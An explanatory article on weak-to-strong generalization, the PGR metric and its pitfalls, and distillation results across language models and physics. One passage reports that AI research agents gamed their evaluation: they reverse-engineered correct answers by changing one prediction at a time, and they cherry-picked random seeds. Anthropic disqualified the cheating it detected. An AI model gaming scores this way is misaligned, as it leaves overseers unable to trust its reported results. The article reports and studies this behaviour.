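PGR = (student trained on the teacher's labels − teacher) ÷ (student trained on ground truth − teacher)

In the example, this is (72 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that matches a student trained on ground truth gets 1.

PGR leaves out the student's score before training, so a student that started at 72% and learned nothing would also get 0.6. PGR is also unreliable when the gap between the teacher's score and the comparison student's is small. If the teacher scored 78%, a one-point error in the student's score would change the PGR by 0.5. A poorly trained comparison student inflates the PGR. If that student reached only 75% instead of 80%, the PGR would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

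*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats the score of a student trained on ground truth as an upper bound. This score is a useful reference point, but a student trained on the teacher's outputs could exceed it, because those outputs may contain information that a limited set of correct answers does not.

### The experiments that introduced the measure

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, introduced PGR in 2023 to study whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Small models served as teachers in place of people. The researchers fine-tuned each small pretrained model on ground-truth labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

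| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

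Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but how much they gained depended heavily on the task. Larger students recovered more of the gap than smaller ones on the language tasks and less of it on chess puzzles.

Changing how the student was trained helped in some settings. On the language tasks, an extra term in the loss rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, though smaller students did slightly worse with it. For chatbot preferences, PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when the student first trained on the text of the conversations without seeing which answers people preferred.

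Burns and colleagues also split their results by whether the teacher was right. Students often agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. If a teacher is 60% accurate and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, at least 15 of every 100 answers are shared mistakes. Larger students shared fewer of the teacher's mistakes, although they had more capacity to copy them. The confidence term worked mainly by reducing these shared mistakes.

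Pretraining probably explains much of the gain. On many of the tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly answered examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so those models could already do most of what the tasks required. Burns and colleagues warn that the pretraining data probably included questions similar to the test questions, which would make their results too optimistic for tasks that people haven't written about.

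### Predicting the gain from the models' mistakes

Goel and colleagues asked why some tasks bring larger gains than others. They adapted a replication of the OpenAI experiments by Scherlis and colleagues, which used publicly available models. Four teachers with 1 to 3 billion parameters labelled data for three students with 7 to 9 billion, making 12 pairs, and each pair trained on 15 language tasks. The average accuracies were:

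| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Same student trained on ground truth | 86.3% |

The students improved by 7.4 points but beat their teachers by only 3.3. These averages correspond to a PGR of about 0.46.

Before training, Goel and colleagues measured how similar each student's answers were to its teacher's. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

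similarity = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each have 80% accuracy on questions with two options. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full version of this measure uses the probabilities the models give each option instead of just their final answers.

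Students improved more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85. This is probably largely because a student that starts far behind its teacher gives different answers and also has more to learn. After adjusting for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation. Similarity also predicts how much the student will improve on its starting accuracy, which is not the same as whether it will pass the teacher. Still, unlike the misfit, similarity can be measured before the student trains on any of the teacher's labels, though like the expansion check, it requires some known answers.

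Goel and colleagues then looked at questions that only one of two models answered correctly, the teacher or a student trained on ground truth. When only the student trained on ground truth was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time. It must have drawn on something besides the teacher's answers to those questions, and they credit its pretraining. When only the teacher was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42.2% of the time. They take this as evidence that it learned something from the teacher that the other student did not learn from ground truth.

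The second conclusion is less certain. Two training runs on the same ground truth would also disagree on some questions, so the student may have got some of these right by chance. Training the comparison student a second time would show how many. There were also few such questions. The reported averages imply that the teacher was the only one right on about 3 questions in 100, while the student trained on ground truth was the only one right on about 10.

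The same study compared 130 language models and found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. If this continues, a new student may have less to learn from other leading models.

### Results from AI researchers

More recent methods have nearly closed the gap on some tasks. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports that improving both the labels and the questions raised PGR to as much as 1 on mathematics for some models.

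Anthropic's 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, work on the problem in parallel. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

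Several of the agents' methods used the student's existing knowledge to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the labels that best fitted the student's representation of the data, partly by checking whether similar examples had the same label. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated when the teacher was likely to be wrong and relied more on the student's predictions in those cases.

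The results on other tasks were more mixed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, while the second best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's own preferences.

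The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which makes the 0.97 less reliable than a score from a single final test. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best result. If 20 equally good training runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best one will score about 1.9 points above average by luck. That adds 0.09 to the PGR when the gap is 20 points and 0.37 when it is 5 points.

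Some agents worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Running the programs is a legitimate external check if the goal is an accurate student, but it doesn't measure how much a student can learn from its teacher. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and they recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

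### Doing better than training on ground truth

A student can beat its teacher without having benefited from the teacher's labels. A developer with plenty of ground truth could train the student on it directly, so the teacher's labels are worth using only if adding them improves the result.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested this in the pretraining of language models, where the ground truth is the token that actually comes next in a text. Their student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens, learning from both the actual text and a teacher's predictions. They compared it with the same student trained on the text alone, which averaged 40.1% on 15 benchmarks. These are four of the 24 teachers they tried:

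| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's accuracy | Student's relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 30 billion | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | 39.9% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 43.2% | 4.3% |
| 8 billion | 300 billion | 46.6% | 2.8% |

The student could beat the weakest of these teachers without learning from it. It gained most from teachers that remained more accurate than it was, though the strongest teacher was not the most useful. A 4.3% improvement is only about 1.7 percentage points here, which would leave the student below 43.2%.

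The smallest gains should be treated with some caution, because Lu and Liu tried six ways of weighting the teacher's predictions against the text and reported the best one for each type of test, which slightly favours distillation. The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher in the table made the student a little worse at predicting text. Training on the teacher's predictions alone was generally worse than training on both the predictions and the text.

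A teacher can also speed up learning without changing the final result. Suppose 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. The ground truth for each patient is yes or no, while a perfect teacher answers 70% every time. A student will eventually learn 70% from either, but it learns faster from the teacher because its labels don't vary between patients. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proves this for a family of simple models when the teacher is the best possible model in that family. In the paper's experiments with GPT-2, students also needed fewer training steps with a teacher, especially on text that was hard to predict.

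Xie and colleagues cite a similar result from larger experiments by Busbridge and colleagues. With enough data, a student with the best available teacher did no better than the same model trained directly on ground truth. A comparison after a single short training run can therefore exaggerate a teacher's value. Repeating the comparison with more data and steps shows whether the advantage lasts.

The result also depends on the choice of test. Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2026) found in *Distilled Pretraining* that models that learned from a teacher during pretraining benefited more from extra computation when answering, but were worse at learning from examples in the prompt.

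A particle physics study shows why results should be split by whether the teacher was right, even when every average improves. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained models to recognise sprays of particles, called jets, that come from top quarks. They paired six teachers with five students and trained each pair three times. The students learned from the correct labels as well as from the teacher. In all 30 pairs, the student had a higher AUC than the same student trained without a teacher.

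Some students also beat their teachers. All five students of the weakest teacher scored above its AUC of 0.98571, but two of them had already done so when trained on the correct labels alone. The plain transformer student is a clearer case, because its AUC was below that teacher's without a teacher (0.98512) and above it with one (0.98617).

Yet in all 30 pairs, the student made more of its teacher's mistakes than it would have without a teacher. The students still improved overall because they avoided many more mistakes on the jets that the teacher classified correctly. On the top-quark jets that the strongest teacher was least sure about, students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and learning from it made them worse. A developer who cares most about such difficult cases might prefer a student trained without a teacher, despite its lower average accuracy.

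### Misleading gains

Using ground truth to decide when to stop training can make a method look better than it is. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the step with the best test score raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by about 0.1 compared with choosing the step by agreement with the teacher's labels. A developer who uses known answers to choose the stopping point should report it, and ideally check whether training on those answers directly would have helped more.

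A test labeled by the teacher measures how well the student agrees with the teacher, so a student can score well on it while being less accurate than its teacher. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) study a simplified network whose teacher lacks one factor that affects the truth. They prove that making this factor more important increases the student's error against the truth but leaves its training and its error against the teacher unchanged, so no test based on the teacher's answers could detect the problem. They suggest comparing the two errors. If the student matches the teacher well but the truth badly, the teacher needs improving, and if it matches neither, the student may be too small.

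If a student was already more accurate than its teacher before training, its improvement over its own earlier score is the evidence that the teacher's labels helped, since it would have beaten the teacher anyway. In *SwS* (2025), a student that had already trained on mathematics generally outperformed the teacher that labelled its next set of problems. Training on those labels still improved the student, after the researchers removed problems on which the two models consistently disagreed.

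A poor prompt can make the teacher look weaker than it is. Suppose a teacher would score 75% with a good prompt but scores 65% because it often answers in the wrong format. A student that learns the right format during training could score 70% and appear to exceed the teacher when it hasn't. A poor prompt can also lower the student's score before training, which exaggerates how much it learned. The developer can avoid both errors by trying several prompts, including some with worked examples, on a separate set of questions and using the best one for each model in the final test.
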